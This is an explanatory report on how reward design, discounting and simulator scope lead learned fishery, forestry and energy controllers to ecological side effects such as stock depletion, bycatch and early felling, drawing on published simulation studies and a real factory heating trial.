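The effect of γ depends on its size relative to r, so a setting that is harmless for one species can be dangerous for another. Training software often sets γ to 0.99 by default. That leaves the stock in the table at 0.48K, but a long-lived species with r = 0.03 at only 0.33K. The factor also applies per step, so a designer who switches from yearly to monthly quotas and keeps 0.99 unintentionally gives future catches less weight. The yearly factor drops to 0.99¹², or 0.89, and the stock with r = 0.3 falls below 0.3K.

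Some published controllers use stronger discounting. In *MOOR*, Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues trained a controller on simulated records of past catches and fishing effort, with catch as the reward and γ = 0.95. They tried three kinds of fish, whose populations multiply by 1.3, 2 or 3 in a year when numbers are low. Their growth equation differs from the logistic one, but the same reasoning applies. If the manager knew the stock exactly, the best policy with this discounting would leave about 21% fewer of the slowest-growing fish than the best policy without it, and only 6% fewer of the fastest-growing. Ju and colleagues judged the policies by discounted catch, and the learned ones did about as well as policies computed from the true model. A policy can score well on this measure while leaving fewer slow-growing fish, because leaving fewer is how it maximizes discounted catch.

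A controller that ignores the future completely (γ = 0) is an extreme case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes one in a simulated logistic fishery, as a comparison for the learning algorithms. This controller maximised the profit of each step and emptied the stock within roughly fifteen steps.

Economists have objected that extinction is "optimal" only if fishing is unrealistically cheap. When fish become scarce, boats burn more fuel to find each one, so at some point the last fish cost more to catch than they sell for. Sinn (1982) added this kind of cost to a model that had predicted extinction for slow-growing species, and found that even a species with very low growth potential should survive. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, assumed instead that the benefit of a catch is not proportional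 to its size, and found extinction optimal only when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential and the stock was already small.

Real fleets pay more to catch fish as they become scarce, but most of the learned controllers were trained without this cost, with the catch as their only reward. The profit-seeking controller in the survey did account for fishing costs, but these rose with the size of the catch and not with the scarcity of the fish, so they did not discourage it from catching the last ones. A fleet might still stop when fishing becomes unprofitable, even if the quota allows more. This is less likely with fish that form dense shoals, because sonar can find them cheaply even when few are left.

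### Four simulated fisheries

With γ close to 1, a catch-only reward protects a single stock fairly well, but its effect on other species is less clear. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared learned controllers with the two classic rules in four simulated fisheries of increasing complexity. The first has one species of fish. A fixed population of predators eats some of the fish each year, and the stock is close to a tipping point beyond which it would crash. The other three fisheries have two competing species of fish, X and Y, and a predator, Z, which eats both and is never caught.

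An episode lasts up to 200 years. Each year the controller sees the exact size of every population and chooses what fraction of the fished species to take, and its reward is the catch. If any population, including Z, falls to 0.05 or below, the episode ends early and the controller receives a penalty of −100/t, where t is the year. Unfished populations range between 0.5 and 1, so this *near-extinction event* is a fall of roughly 90 to 95%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried 101 settings of each classic rule when the boats fished one species and 2,601 when they fished two, and kept the settings that earned the highest reward. They then ran each method for 100 episodes.

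| Model | Species in the water | Species fished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with fixed predation | X | Learned policy matches constant escapement; constant mortality does considerably worse |
| 2 | X, Y and predator Z | X | All methods perform about the same |
| 3 | X, Y and predator Z | X and Y | Learned policy best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
| 4 | As in 3, but X's growth rate halves over the first century, to imitate climate change | X and Y | Same order as in 3 |

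In Models 3 and 4, the learned policy earned a higher reward and had fewer near-extinctions than either classic rule. Fishing at 80% of the best rate made constant mortality safer but reduced the reward considerably. This is good evidence, at least in a small simulated sea, that a learned controller can do less ecological harm than the rules it replaces.

The learned policy may owe some of its advantage to having more information. Each classic rule responds only to the population of the fished species, while the learned policy also uses the predator's population, and it cut fishing on X and Y when Z declined. A hand-written rule that did the same, such as halving the quotas when Z falls below 0.2, might have closed part of the gap, but the study did not include one.

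Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on their choice of parameters. They altered the parameters at random, typically by up to about 20%, and retrained the controller each time. The learned policy kept its advantage over constant escapement, so the finding isn't specific to one set of numbers. But a real fishery would have to rely on a controller trained on inaccurate parameters, and the check doesn't show whether such a controller would still protect the fish.

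### The predator that nobody fishes

Most of the early endings, under every method, came from near-extinctions of Z. The equations explain why. With the study's parameter values, Z changes each year by the fraction

0.1 × (X + 1.1Y − 1)

so it grows only while X + 1.1Y is greater than 1. K is 1 for both fish, so the textbook target for each is 0.5. If the boats hold both species at exactly that level, the sum is 1.05 and Z grows by half a percent a year. The predator therefore has almost no margin when two fisheries each do what a single-species model recommends.

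Fisheries scientists have long known about this problem. *Dynamic Changes in Marine Ecosystems* (National Research Council, 2006), a report to US policymakers, gives the example of cod, which eat a small fish called capelin. Keeping more cod in the sea requires a lower capelin quota than would be needed to protect the capelin alone, and the capelin boats bear the cost. *Direct and ancillary benefits of ecosystem‐based fisheries management in forage fish fisheries* (Sanchirico and Essington, 2021) explains that sardine and anchovy together can strongly affect the numbers of their predators off California, but the quota rules mostly treat the two fish separately. Replacing each rule with its own well-trained controller would keep them separate, and either controller could score almost perfectly while the predators went hungry.

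A controller responds to the predator Z only if its designers include Z. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a fishery, which designers can describe to the controller as one number, the size of the stock, or as part of a wider ecosystem. The action is the same yearly quota in both cases, but the controller will learn a different solution. The single-stock fishery that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used left out predators. In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, the simulator models Z, the controller observes it and the penalty covers it. The study did not train a controller with any of these removed, so how much each one contributes is unknown. In a real sea, the equivalent of Z may be a seabird colony that nobody counts every year.

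### What a collapse costs the controller

The penalty for a near-extinction is large at first and shrinks quickly. With r = K = 1, one fish species can yield at most 0.25 a year, so two yield at most 0.5, and competition and predation lower this further. In year 10 the penalty is 10 points, equal to at least 20 years of catch. It falls to 1 point in year 100, about two years of catch, and to half a point in year 200. An extinction in year 190 is as permanent as one in year 10, but its penalty is about one-twentieth as large.

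Besides incurring the penalty, a controller that nearly wipes out the predator loses all later catch, because the episode ends. In year 100, that loss can reach 50 points, compared with a 1-point penalty. Most of the protection for Z therefore comes from the simulator's rule that fishing stops for good when the predator nearly disappears. No such rule exists at sea, where boats can keep fishing after a predator has gone and may even catch more. The rule is reasonable for training, but keeping only the −100/t term would protect Z much less.

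Both deterrents apply only when Z falls below the threshold. If Z falls from 0.8 to 0.06, which is still above the threshold, and stays there for a century, the controller incurs no penalty. The study's two main measures, the reward and the share of episodes that ran to the end, would not show this decline either, but averaging Z over each episode would. The study's 100 episodes are also too few to reveal rare collapses, as the section on tests discusses.

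Once a collapse looks unavoidable, the deterrents can give the controller a reason to fish harder. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues found this in Model 1, where the learned policy mostly behaved like constant escapement and stopped fishing when the stock dropped below a target, but fished heavily again at very low stock sizes. They trace this to early training, when the half-trained controller often drove the stock towards extinction. If the stock is about to cross the threshold whatever the controller does, catching the remaining fish is worth more than leaving them.

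Suppose that in year t, 0.05 of catchable fish remain and the stock will cross the threshold the next year even without fishing. Catching them now earns 0.05 points but brings the collapse forward by a year, which raises the penalty from 100/(t+1) to 100/t. That increase is 0.9 points in year 10 but only 0.01 points in year 100, so catching the last fish increases the total reward from roughly year 45 onward. The controller doesn't observe the year, so it can't apply this calculation exactly and learns something like an average over the cases it has encountered.

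Training never corrected the controller's heavy fishing at very low stock levels, because the controller soon became good enough that the stock hardly ever fell that low, and it stopped gathering experience there. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues regard these spikes in fishing as minor, since the policy still stops fishing over a wide range just below the target. That is fair for the simulation, but a real stock can also fall very low for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as disease, a warm year or unreported catches. The controller would then encounter a nearly extinct stock for the first time since early training and fish it heavily, so a policy that performs almost perfectly on average can behave worst when the fish are most vulnerable.

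Lapeyrolerie and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated ecosystem near a tipping point, where the controller pays to protect the system. The controller sharply increased its efforts as the tipping point approached, and usually rescued the ecosystem even after it had crossed. But in 3 of 100 runs, the controller stopped spending when the system was close to zero. Stopping can be optimal for the reward as written, since rescue is expensive and uncertain. A conservation agency might disagree if the ecosystem were the last of its kind.

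### Equal catches from very different fishing

The walleye study by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues shows how differently two policies with the same reward can treat the fish. Walleye in Alberta's lakes reproduce erratically. In the simulation, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The model follows 20 age groups of fish for 1,000 years, and the controller sees only a survey, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers trained controllers on three different rewards and tested each on 500 episodes:

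- *yield*, the total weight caught
- *steady catch*, the yearly catch raised to the power 0.6, which makes one huge year worth less than several moderate ones
- *trophy*, the weight of caught fish older than 10 years, with younger fish worth nothing

| Rule | Yield | Steady catch | Trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction every year | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Precautionary rule, default settings | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
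| Precautionary rule, optimised settings | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Learned, sees total weight of fish | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Learned, sees total weight and average weight per fish | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

A yield of 250 over 1,000 years is a quarter of a kilogram per hectare of lake each year. The three rules with the highest yields are within about 1.5% of each other, while a single rule's yield typically varied by about 10% between episodes. Learning brought no gain here over a well-tuned simple rule. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's project summary, *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, reports that reinforcement learning could not outperform the classic solutions on yield or consistency of catch.

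The strategies fished very differently. The same-fraction rule took 13% of the vulnerable fish every year. The optimised precautionary rule took none when the survey found less than 0.42 kg per hectare, and up to 63% when it found more than 2.13 kg. The learned policy that received average weight as an input fished in pulses. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues conclude that a manager can choose among many strategies without losing yield. This helps a manager who also wants to protect something else, but training that rewards only yield does not favour the strategies that protect it, and can produce any of them.

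The rules' results differed much more under the trophy reward. Only the learned policy that had the average weight as an input did well, scoring about 30% higher than the rest. After a year that produced unusually many young fish, it limited fishing for roughly a decade while they grew, then took about 75% of the fish vulnerable to capture in a short period. Nothing went wrong in training, and the controller found a strategy that fisheries scientists already knew to be optimal when boats can't avoid catching fish of all ages. But the boats catch walleye from about age 5, and the reward counts only fish above age 10, so the fish caught between those ages died without adding to the reward.

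Losing three quarters of a lake's vulnerable walleye in a few years also affects the species that walleye eat, but the simulator contains no other species, so it could not show this. Its breeding model also treats every kilogram of mature fish as equally fertile. The National Research Council describes studies of Pacific rockfish in which older females produced larvae far more likely to survive, and warns that taking the largest fish can favour slow-growing fish over generations. If walleye resemble rockfish in either respect, a policy that targets the oldest fish would do damage that the simulator does not model.

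Policies with similar yields can leave different numbers of fish because the growth curve is almost flat near its peak at K/2. If a stock is a fraction d below K/2, its yearly yield falls by only a fraction d². Leaving 10% fewer fish therefore reduces the catch by 1%, and leaving 30% fewer reduces it by 9%. A predator can be much more sensitive to the same change. In the three-species sea, holding X and Y at 0.5 each lets Z grow slowly, but holding both at 0.45 makes Z shrink by about 0.55% a year, or 42% over a century. Ignoring competition and predation, the catches of X and Y differ by only 1% between the two cases.

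Training is noisy, so a 1% difference in reward is a weak signal, and which of two nearly equal policies the algorithm learns may depend on the random numbers it started with. *Pretty Darn Good Control* provides some evidence of this. When the researchers tuned constant escapement for Model 4, they found a ridge of settings with no discernible difference in performance, and each repeat of the search ended at a different pair of targets for X and Y. The choice of pair could matter much more to a seabird that eats only Y.

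A reward that sums the catch over years doesn't distinguish a steady harvest of 13% from a pulse of 75%, and one that sums over species treats a tonne of one species as a substitute for a tonne of another. Designers can still protect the stock at little loss, because the growth curve is nearly flat near the optimum. A policy that leaves 10% more fish than the optimum reduces the catch by about 1%.

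### Bycatch and the seabed

Fishing gear also catches species that the boats aren't after, called *bycatch*. Studies of learned quota controllers that include bycatch are hard to find, so the evidence comes from conventional fishery models. The logistic equation shows the danger. Suppose that a fleet trawls for a fish with a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.6 a year, and that the same nets take a skate with r = 0.1 at half the rate. The best constant fishing mortality for the target fish is r/2, or 30% a year. The skate then loses 15% a year, more than its maximum growth of 10%, and declines to extinction, while the target stock stays at half its unfished size and the reward is at its maximum. To keep the skate at half its natural number, the fleet would have to cut its mortality on the target fish to 10% a year, reducing its catch by 44%.

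Human managers face the same trade-off. FishSec (2025), in a briefing by campaign groups, argues that EU and UK quota decisions for mixed fisheries have mostly favoured the most productive or profitable stocks at the expense of vulnerable ones. A controller trained on catch alone would do the same, more consistently. ProByFish, a European research project, used simulations of mixed fisheries to test whether sustainable quotas for the target species also protect the bycatch (Thünen Institute, 2022). The project's summary, *ProByFish*, reports that in every simulation, fishing effort had to fall to make bycatch sustainable for as many species as possible. More selective nets and closed areas sometimes made fishing less efficient, so the boats fished more to compensate and undid part of the benefit.

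Because of that side effect, a controller with a bycatch limit will overestimate how well the limit works if its simulator leaves out the fleet's response. The actions available to the controller also matter. *Navigating complexity*, a simulation of six species in the snapper-grouper fishery off the southeastern United States, points out that separate quotas for each species can be wasteful, because boats that have used up one quota keep fishing for the rest and throw the unwanted fish back. It compared limits on when and where boats fish, and no single measure worked best for every species and for both commercial and recreational fishers. A controller that can only set a tonnage for each species couldn't use any of these measures.

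The same limitation applies to habitat. Heavy nets dragged along the bottom can destroy coral and sponge beds. The damage depends on where the boats go and what gear they use, and a yearly quota controls neither. The boats could take the same 7,500 tonnes from sand or from a coral bed, and a controller that sets only the total would receive the same reward. Chapman and colleagues mention closures that shift over time and space as an alternative action for a fishery controller. This could let a controller move boats off a coral bed, but training would favor this only if the simulator included the coral and the reward counted it.

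### Several fleets, one stock

If two countries share a stock and each trains a controller on its own catch, each controller has much less incentive to leave fish in the water. With r = 0.3, a tonne left behind grows to at most 1.3 tonnes by next year, and if the other fleet takes half, only 0.65 tonnes come back. For each controller, this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5, far below the 0.769 at which extinction becomes optimal, even if neither country discounts future catches. This assumes that the other fleet takes whatever it can, which a treaty might prevent.

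*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) simulates a fishery of this kind, with 4 to 20 harvesters who each earn only their own catch. The stock starts at its maximum of 3,000 fish, the growth rate r is 0.3, and each harvester may ask for up to 100 fish a round. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery ends and all later rewards are zero. Regrowth can replace at most 225 fish a round. If 20 harvesters all ask for the maximum, they take 2,000 fish in the first round and the rest in the second, while 4 harvesters need 13 rounds to clear out the stock. The permanent loss of rewards gives the harvesters a strong collective reason to hold back, but one who does so alone can't prevent the collapse.

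One way to avoid depletion is to change how the controllers learn. In *Kant-Q* (2026), the agents that share a simulated lake learn a single action for all of them, so each effectively chooses what everyone will do. The lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent when full, and the fish left each month double, up to that limit. Each agent caught 120 tons over 12 months, an average of 10 a month, and the fish population survived. The method relies on all the agents being alike. Real fleets differ in size, costs and the fish they want, and a trawler owner has little reason to adopt an algorithm that assumes everyone else will show the same restraint.

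## How can a controller that decides on felling and thinning damage a forest?

A forest controller can decide how many trees to plant, which species to mix, when to thin a stand (fell some of its trees so that the rest grow faster), when to fell it completely, and where to fight fires. It usually acts once a year or once every five years, and a planting decision can take a century to have its full effect. A controller is usually rewarded for timber income, which can lead it to fell trees before they have stored much carbon or become useful to wildlife. It may also fell them early only because its simulated episode is about to end. Researchers have measured some of these losses in simulation, but they have so far only inferred the harms to soil, streams and fire-prone landscapes.

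Gnista (2024), in *Economic optimization of boreal Norway spruce forest management with coarse woody debris*, used a typical timber reward for a simulated spruce stand in Finland. Every five years the controller does one of three things:

- nothing, which earns 0
- thinning, which earns the timber income minus the felling cost and a fixed cost for planning and bringing in machines
- *clear-cutting*, or felling every tree, which earns the timber income minus the same kinds of cost and the cost of replanting

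Dead logs, soil and streams affect this reward only if they change later timber income.

### The best age to fell a stand

Suppose that t years after planting, a stand holds this many cubic metres of wood per hectare:

V(t) = 400(1 − e^(−0.03t))³

The stand grows fastest at about 37 years and levels off at 400 cubic metres. To keep the example simple, the timber price is constant, planting and felling cost nothing, the discount rate is 3% a year, and the owner plants and fells only once. Waiting pays as long as the wood grows by more than 3% a year. The growth rate is

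V′/V = 0.09e^(−0.03t) / (1 − e^(−0.03t))

and it falls to 0.03 when e^(−0.03t) = 1/4, which is at 46 years. The stand then holds 169 cubic metres.

If standing wood is also worth 2% of its timber price each year, for the carbon it stores or the animals it shelters, waiting is worthwhile as long as the wood grows by more than 1% a year. Growth falls to that rate when e^(−0.03t) = 1/10, at 77 years, with 292 cubic metres of wood.

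| Reward counts | Felling age | Volume felled | Average volume standing | Timber per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber only | 46 years | 169 m³ | 62 m³ | 3.7 m³ |
| Timber, plus 2% a year for standing wood | 77 years | 292 m³ | 131 m³ | 3.8 m³ |

A controller rewarded only for timber fells trees at 46 years rather than 77. This leaves less than half as much wood standing on average, and a bird that needs 60-year-old trees would have none. Felling at 77 years produces slightly more timber per year, but the controller fells earlier because it discounts future timber, which favours a smaller stock here as it does in a fishery. Discounted to the present, felling at 46 years is worth 42 cubic metres of timber and felling at 77 is worth only 29.

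If standing wood were worth 3% a year or more, the best policy would be never to fell, so a small change in that value can turn a working forest into a reserve.

Most owners replant, and this favours earlier felling because every year that old trees stay on the land delays the next crop. If replanting is free and the cycle repeats for ever, the best felling age for timber drops to 37 years, at a volume of 119 cubic metres. Foresters call this the Faustmann problem, after the nineteenth-century German forester who worked on it.

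### Felling because the episode ends

A simulated episode must end, and if the reward gives no value to trees still standing on the last day, the best policy is to sell them before then. *Regression Monte Carlo for Impulse Control* (Ludkovski, 2022) gives an example. Its method, a relative of reinforcement learning, simulates many random futures and works backwards from the final date, estimating the value of waiting at each step. In the paper's version of the Faustmann problem, a manager leases a forest for five years. The model represents the forest only by the money value of its timber, which fluctuates at random. Each felling costs 1 unit, the discount rate is 10% a year, and trees left at the end of the lease have no value.

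With no deadline, the manager should fell once the timber's value reaches 1.84 units. Under the lease, this threshold falls as the deadline approaches, until the manager fells even a stand that would sell for no profit. The threshold is also below 1.84 earlier in the lease, partly because the manager can act only at fixed intervals.

Felling at the end makes sense when a lease is expiring. A trained controller may do the same even though its deadline is often only the point at which the simulator resets. If a controller is trained on the example stand in 50-year episodes that start from bare ground, and is rewarded only for timber, it still fells at 46 years. One that also earns 2% a year for standing wood should wait until 77, but it would fell at 50, with 188 cubic metres, because it gets no reward for wood left when the episode ends. The payment for carbon or habitat then delays felling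 by 4 years instead of 31.

The remedy is to credit the controller with the future value of the trees still standing at the end. Ludkovski does this in another example, about a firm's investments, giving the final state the value of its expected later income. In the example stand, the trees at year 50 are worth as much as 218 cubic metres of timber if they stand until year 77, so a controller credited with that amount would leave them alone. Crediting them at their timber price, 188 cubic metres, would only make it indifferent between felling and leaving them. The remedy also doesn't help with values that the reward never includes.

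### Learned harvests in simulated Finnish stands

Much of the research on learned harvesting comes from Pekka Malo, Olli Tahvonen and their co-workers in Finland. In *Reinforcement Learning in Optimizing Forest Management* (2021), they trained a controller to choose between thinning and clear-cutting from any starting state. They found that the risk of natural disasters acts like a higher interest rate. In the example stand, a 1% chance each year that a storm destroys everything lowers the best felling age from 46 years to 39. But in their simulations, this risk tended to shift the policy from clear-cutting to *continuous cover*, in which foresters remove some trees at intervals and never leave the ground bare. Species that need permanent shade could benefit from this even if the trees are younger on average.

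The growth model matters as well as the reward. Malo and colleagues grouped trees by size, while Tahvonen, Suominen and colleagues (2022) modelled them in more detail in *Optimizing high-dimensional stochastic forestry via reinforcement learning* and found that the commonly used size-group model overestimates profit and shifts the timing of harvests. A controller trained on the simpler model would fell real trees at the wrong age, which would change the forest's carbon and habitat even with the same reward.

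Gnista added deadwood to this family of models. About 500 rare or endangered species in Finnish forests depend on deadwood, and its scarcity is a major cause of biodiversity loss there. The table compares long-run averages per hectare for a stand whose controller optimizes only for timber and for an unharvested stand.

| Per hectare | Timber only, 1% interest | Timber only, 3% interest | Never harvested |
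|---|---|---|---|
| Deadwood | 14.4 m³ | 7.5 m³ | 136.1 m³ |
| Carbon in living trees | 67 t | 40 t | 143 t |
| Carbon in soil | 138 t | 93 t | 234 t |
| Carbon in wood products | 25 t | 20 t | 0 t |
| Total carbon | 230 t | 153 t | 377 t |

At 3% interest, the timber policy leaves about 6% of the deadwood and 41% of the carbon found in an untouched forest. Gnista measured these large losses directly in the simulation, but they don't show that a learned controller does more damage than a forester who is also trying to maximise timber income. Real deadwood losses may be larger, because harvesting machines can crush dead trees, which in the model disappear only by decay.

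Adding a price for deadwood to the reward had little effect until the price was very high. At 3% interest, a price of 380 euros per cubic metre raised the average amount of deadwood from 7.5 to only 10.0 cubic metres. At 400 euros, the average jumped to 138 because the controller almost stopped harvesting. Reaching a modest deadwood target cost much less when the interest rate was low. At 1%, reaching 20 cubic metres cost less than 10% of the discounted value of the timber, and reaching 40 cost less than 20%.

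A reward for deadwood can also fail to produce thick logs, which are especially scarce in Finland. At 1% interest, a deadwood price of 420 euros produced 42 cubic metres, none of it from trees thicker than 40 centimetres. A carbon price of 100 euros per tonne of CO2 produced slightly less deadwood, 38 cubic metres, but 17% of it was that thick, because storing carbon favours large old trees. The carbon price would therefore be better for beetles that need thick logs.

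*Assessing economic benefits and costs of carbon sinks in boreal rotation forestry* (Parkatti, Suominen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in carbon storage for Scots pine. At 1% interest, raising the carbon price from zero to 100 euros increased the long-run carbon stock by 122%, so the policy that counted only timber stored less than half as much. With a high enough carbon price, the controller stopped thinning and only clear-cut, at longer and longer intervals. According to Gnista, *Optimizing high-dimensional forestry for wood production and carbon sinks* (Tahvonen, Suominen and colleagues, 2024) also found that carbon pricing moves the best policy from continuous cover to clear-cutting.

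A clear-cut removes the shade from the forest floor and can wash soil and nutrients into streams. This suggests that a controller rewarded for carbon might cause a different side effect from one rewarded for timber. The net effect isn't obvious, because in Gnista's spruce stand the switch replaced a partial harvest every 25 to 30 years with a clear-cut only about every 240 years or more.

### Carbon and frozen ground in BoreaRL

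In the far north, a controller rewarded for storing carbon in trees can put the carbon in the soil at risk. Much of the carbon there lies in *permafrost*, ground that stays frozen all year, and the trees above it affect how warm it gets. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon, but they are dark and absorb more of the sun's heat. They also catch falling snow, which leaves less on the ground to insulate it from the winter cold. Birches and other deciduous trees reflect more sunlight but let a deep layer of snow build up and insulate the soil.

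*BoreaRL* simulates these effects in half-hour steps. An episode lasts 50 years. Once a year the controller adds or removes up to 100 trees per hectare, or leaves the number unchanged, and chooses one of five conifer shares from 0 to 100%. It receives two rewards, each limited to between −1 and 1:

- carbon: the year's change in stored carbon, in kilograms per square metre, divided by 2, minus penalties for overcrowding and implausibly large stocks
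- permafrost: (heat leaving the deep soil − 2.5 × heat entering it) / 40

Heat entering the ground is multiplied by 2.5 because thawing is often irreversible. If 30 units of heat leave the ground in a year and 15 enter, the ground cools overall, but the reward is (30 − 37.5)/40, or −0.19.

A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the carbon reward counts, and the remainder is the weight on the permafrost reward. The developers trained a controller with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on randomly generated sites. They also trained a *selective* version that skipped some sites during training. The table gives average totals over 100 simulated runs. The best possible score for each objective is roughly 50.

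| Controller | Weight on carbon | Carbon score | Permafrost score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| Standard | 0.6 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Standard | 1 | 7.1 | −1.5 |
| Selective | 0 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Selective | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Selective | 1 | 10.0 | 7.3 |

The standard controller did worst on permafrost when only carbon counted toward its reward, as one would expect of a side effect. But it did almost as badly when only permafrost counted, which is underperformance rather than a side effect. The developers attribute this underperformance to a steady carbon signal that drowned out the noisier signal from the soil. The standard controller scored 4.7 on the combined reward, averaged over all the weights, compared with 4.3 for a fixed rule that aimed for 1,000 trees per hectare.

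For the selective controller, moving all the weight from permafrost to carbon lowered the permafrost score by 0.5 points, well within the spread between runs, and raised the carbon score by 7.5 points. A reward for carbon alone therefore did almost no harm to permafrost. The training sites may partly explain this. The accepted sites were mostly north of 60° latitude and had little potential for warming, about 0.5 units of heat compared with 8 at the rejected ones. An agency responsible for a southern forest can't reject it the way the filter rejected sites. The filter accepted mostly northern sites, which is odd because it scored them with a network that the developers had filled with random numbers and never trained.

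When the developers trained separate controllers with a fixed weight, the one rewarded only for carbon raised the stand to 1,280 trees per hectare. The one rewarded only for permafrost stayed near 1,000, though the developers caution that it may have failed to learn. The heavier penalty on warming seems to have been worthwhile. It cut the heat entering the ground to 0.1 units, from about 5 under a reward that treated warming and cooling equally, and the carbon score barely changed (7.8 compared with 7.9).

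*BoreaRL* credits the controller with 70–80% of the carbon in the trees it thins, on the grounds that the carbon stays in wood products. The simulator's description includes no later release of this carbon, although paper products rot or burn within years. The Finnish carbon models subtract these emissions. A *BoreaRL* controller could therefore earn some of its carbon reward by moving carbon out of the forest into products whose later emissions are not counted. *BoreaRL* presents the simulator as a way to generate hypotheses and states that real use would first require calibration against field data.

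### Species, soil and water

The studies differ in which parts of the forest they record.

| Study | Deadwood | Species | Soil | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludkovski | No | No | No | No |
| Malo and colleagues | No | Mix of tree species | No | No |
| Parkatti and colleagues; Tahvonen and colleagues (2024) | No | One tree species | Carbon | No |
| Gnista | Volume and thickness | One tree species | Carbon | No |
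| *BoreaRL* | Only as soil carbon | Share of conifers | Carbon and heat | Soil moisture and snow, but no streams |

None of them simulates an animal, a fungus or a stream, so the loss of deadwood-dependent species is inferred from the loss of deadwood, though this inference is fairly safe. Damage from heavy machines, which compact the soil and cut ruts that drain into streams, is a weaker inference. In Gnista's stand, the timber policy harvested every 25 years at 3% interest and every 30 at 1%, so a higher interest rate would bring the machines in more often. The fixed cost of each harvest is in the reward for purely financial reasons, but it also protects the soil by making frequent harvests expensive.

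Most of these studies also optimise one stand at a time. A company that applied the same policy to a thousand hectares planted in the same year would fell all of it at about the same time, leaving animals nowhere nearby to go. A simulation of a single stand cannot show this effect. Gnista cites a Finnish study in which planning across the landscape improved ecological benefits by 100–270% for the same income. A controller with data on only one stand could not find those gains, even if its reward included ecological benefits.

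### Fire

*BoreaRL* treats fire as a random event that the controller can't fight. The base chance is 0.01–0.05% a year, or one fire every 2,000 to 10,000 years, before adjustments for drought and for conifers, which burn more easily. Many real boreal forests burn far more often. If fires in the simulator stay nearly that rare after the adjustments, a controller rewarded for carbon gains little by avoiding flammable conifers, and it could leave a real forest more exposed to fire than its score reflects.

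Other controllers act on fire directly, such as the one in *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention*, which places firebreaks. A firebreak is a strip cleared of vegetation to stop a fire from spreading, and one 30 metres wide removes 3 hectares of forest per kilometre. If the reward counts only the area saved from burning, it includes no penalty for clearing those hectares, even if they contain the last old trees in the district.

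Putting fires out can do more damage than clearing strips, because small fires remove the dead branches and brush that feed large ones. Suppose a forest has a small fire every ten years, and the controller loses 1 point for each. If it puts them all out, which carries no penalty, fuel builds up until an unstoppable fire breaks out in year 40. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the four small fires carry a total discounted penalty of 1.30 points, while the large fire carries only 0.13 for each point of damage it does. The controller will therefore suppress every small fire unless the large one is more than ten times as damaging as a small one. Without discounting, the threshold would be four times. If each episode covers a single fire season, the controller's return never includes the large fire, so suppression always scores best.

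This is an inference from how fuel builds up and how discounting works, and the example's numbers are invented. Testing it would require a simulator that tracks fuel from one fire to the next over several decades. The simulator would also need to include species that depend on fire, such as pines whose cones open only in its heat, because a reward for area saved counts every burn as a loss.

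## What has happened when such controllers ran on real equipment?

Learned controllers have run real cooling plants, heating systems and batteries, mostly in trials that lasted between an hour and a few months. Several cut energy use by about 10 to 20%. One easily outperformed a simple rule in simulation but did worse than the rule on the real plant. Most of these trials were designed to measure energy, cost or comfort, so they give only a partial view of side effects.

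### How far each sector has gone

The fishery and forest controllers described in the two previous sections ran only in simulators. Testing them on real fisheries and forests is difficult partly because it would take so long. The factory controller described below made a decision every three minutes, or 1,440 in a three-day trial. A controller that sets one quota a year would need 1,440 years to make as many. Judging a policy takes fewer decisions than that, but one round of the pulse fishing that the walleye controller learned takes more than ten years, and one felling cycle takes several decades. A manager who tried the fishing policy would also be experimenting on the lake's only stock.

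In the power sector, the line-switching and dam controllers also ran on simulated systems, but some power plants have tried learned control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists two cases. One is a gas-turbine controller that Siemens Energy and DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, developed in 2019. The other is DeepThermal, which adjusts combustion in coal-fired power stations and learned from their past operating records. The DeepThermal tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, which is long enough to measure coal use and chimney emissions but too short to show wear on the boiler. Measuring both matters because the hotter combustion that saves coal tends to form more nitrogen oxides.

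### The factory heating trial in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reports a trial at the ETA Research Factory, a test site of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. Its heating network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity together, as well as a gas boiler and a storage tank. Every three minutes the controller chose one of three settings for each of the four devices. The network had to supply water at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C otherwise.

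The reward was the negative sum of electricity, gas and maintenance costs and penalties for missing the target temperature, switching devices on, running a heat and power unit for less than three hours, and ending an episode early. The researchers also measured CO2 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), but the reward as they describe it has no CO2 term.

The controller trained in a simulator that the researchers had adjusted to match the real plant. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals were within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. Several of the adjusted values were at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that they were compensating for something missing from the simulator or for faulty measurements.

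The researchers compared the controller with the factory's existing rules, first over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real plant.

| Measure | Simulated: rules | Simulated: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, ct/kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| CO2, g/kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
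| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| System wear, hours (higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

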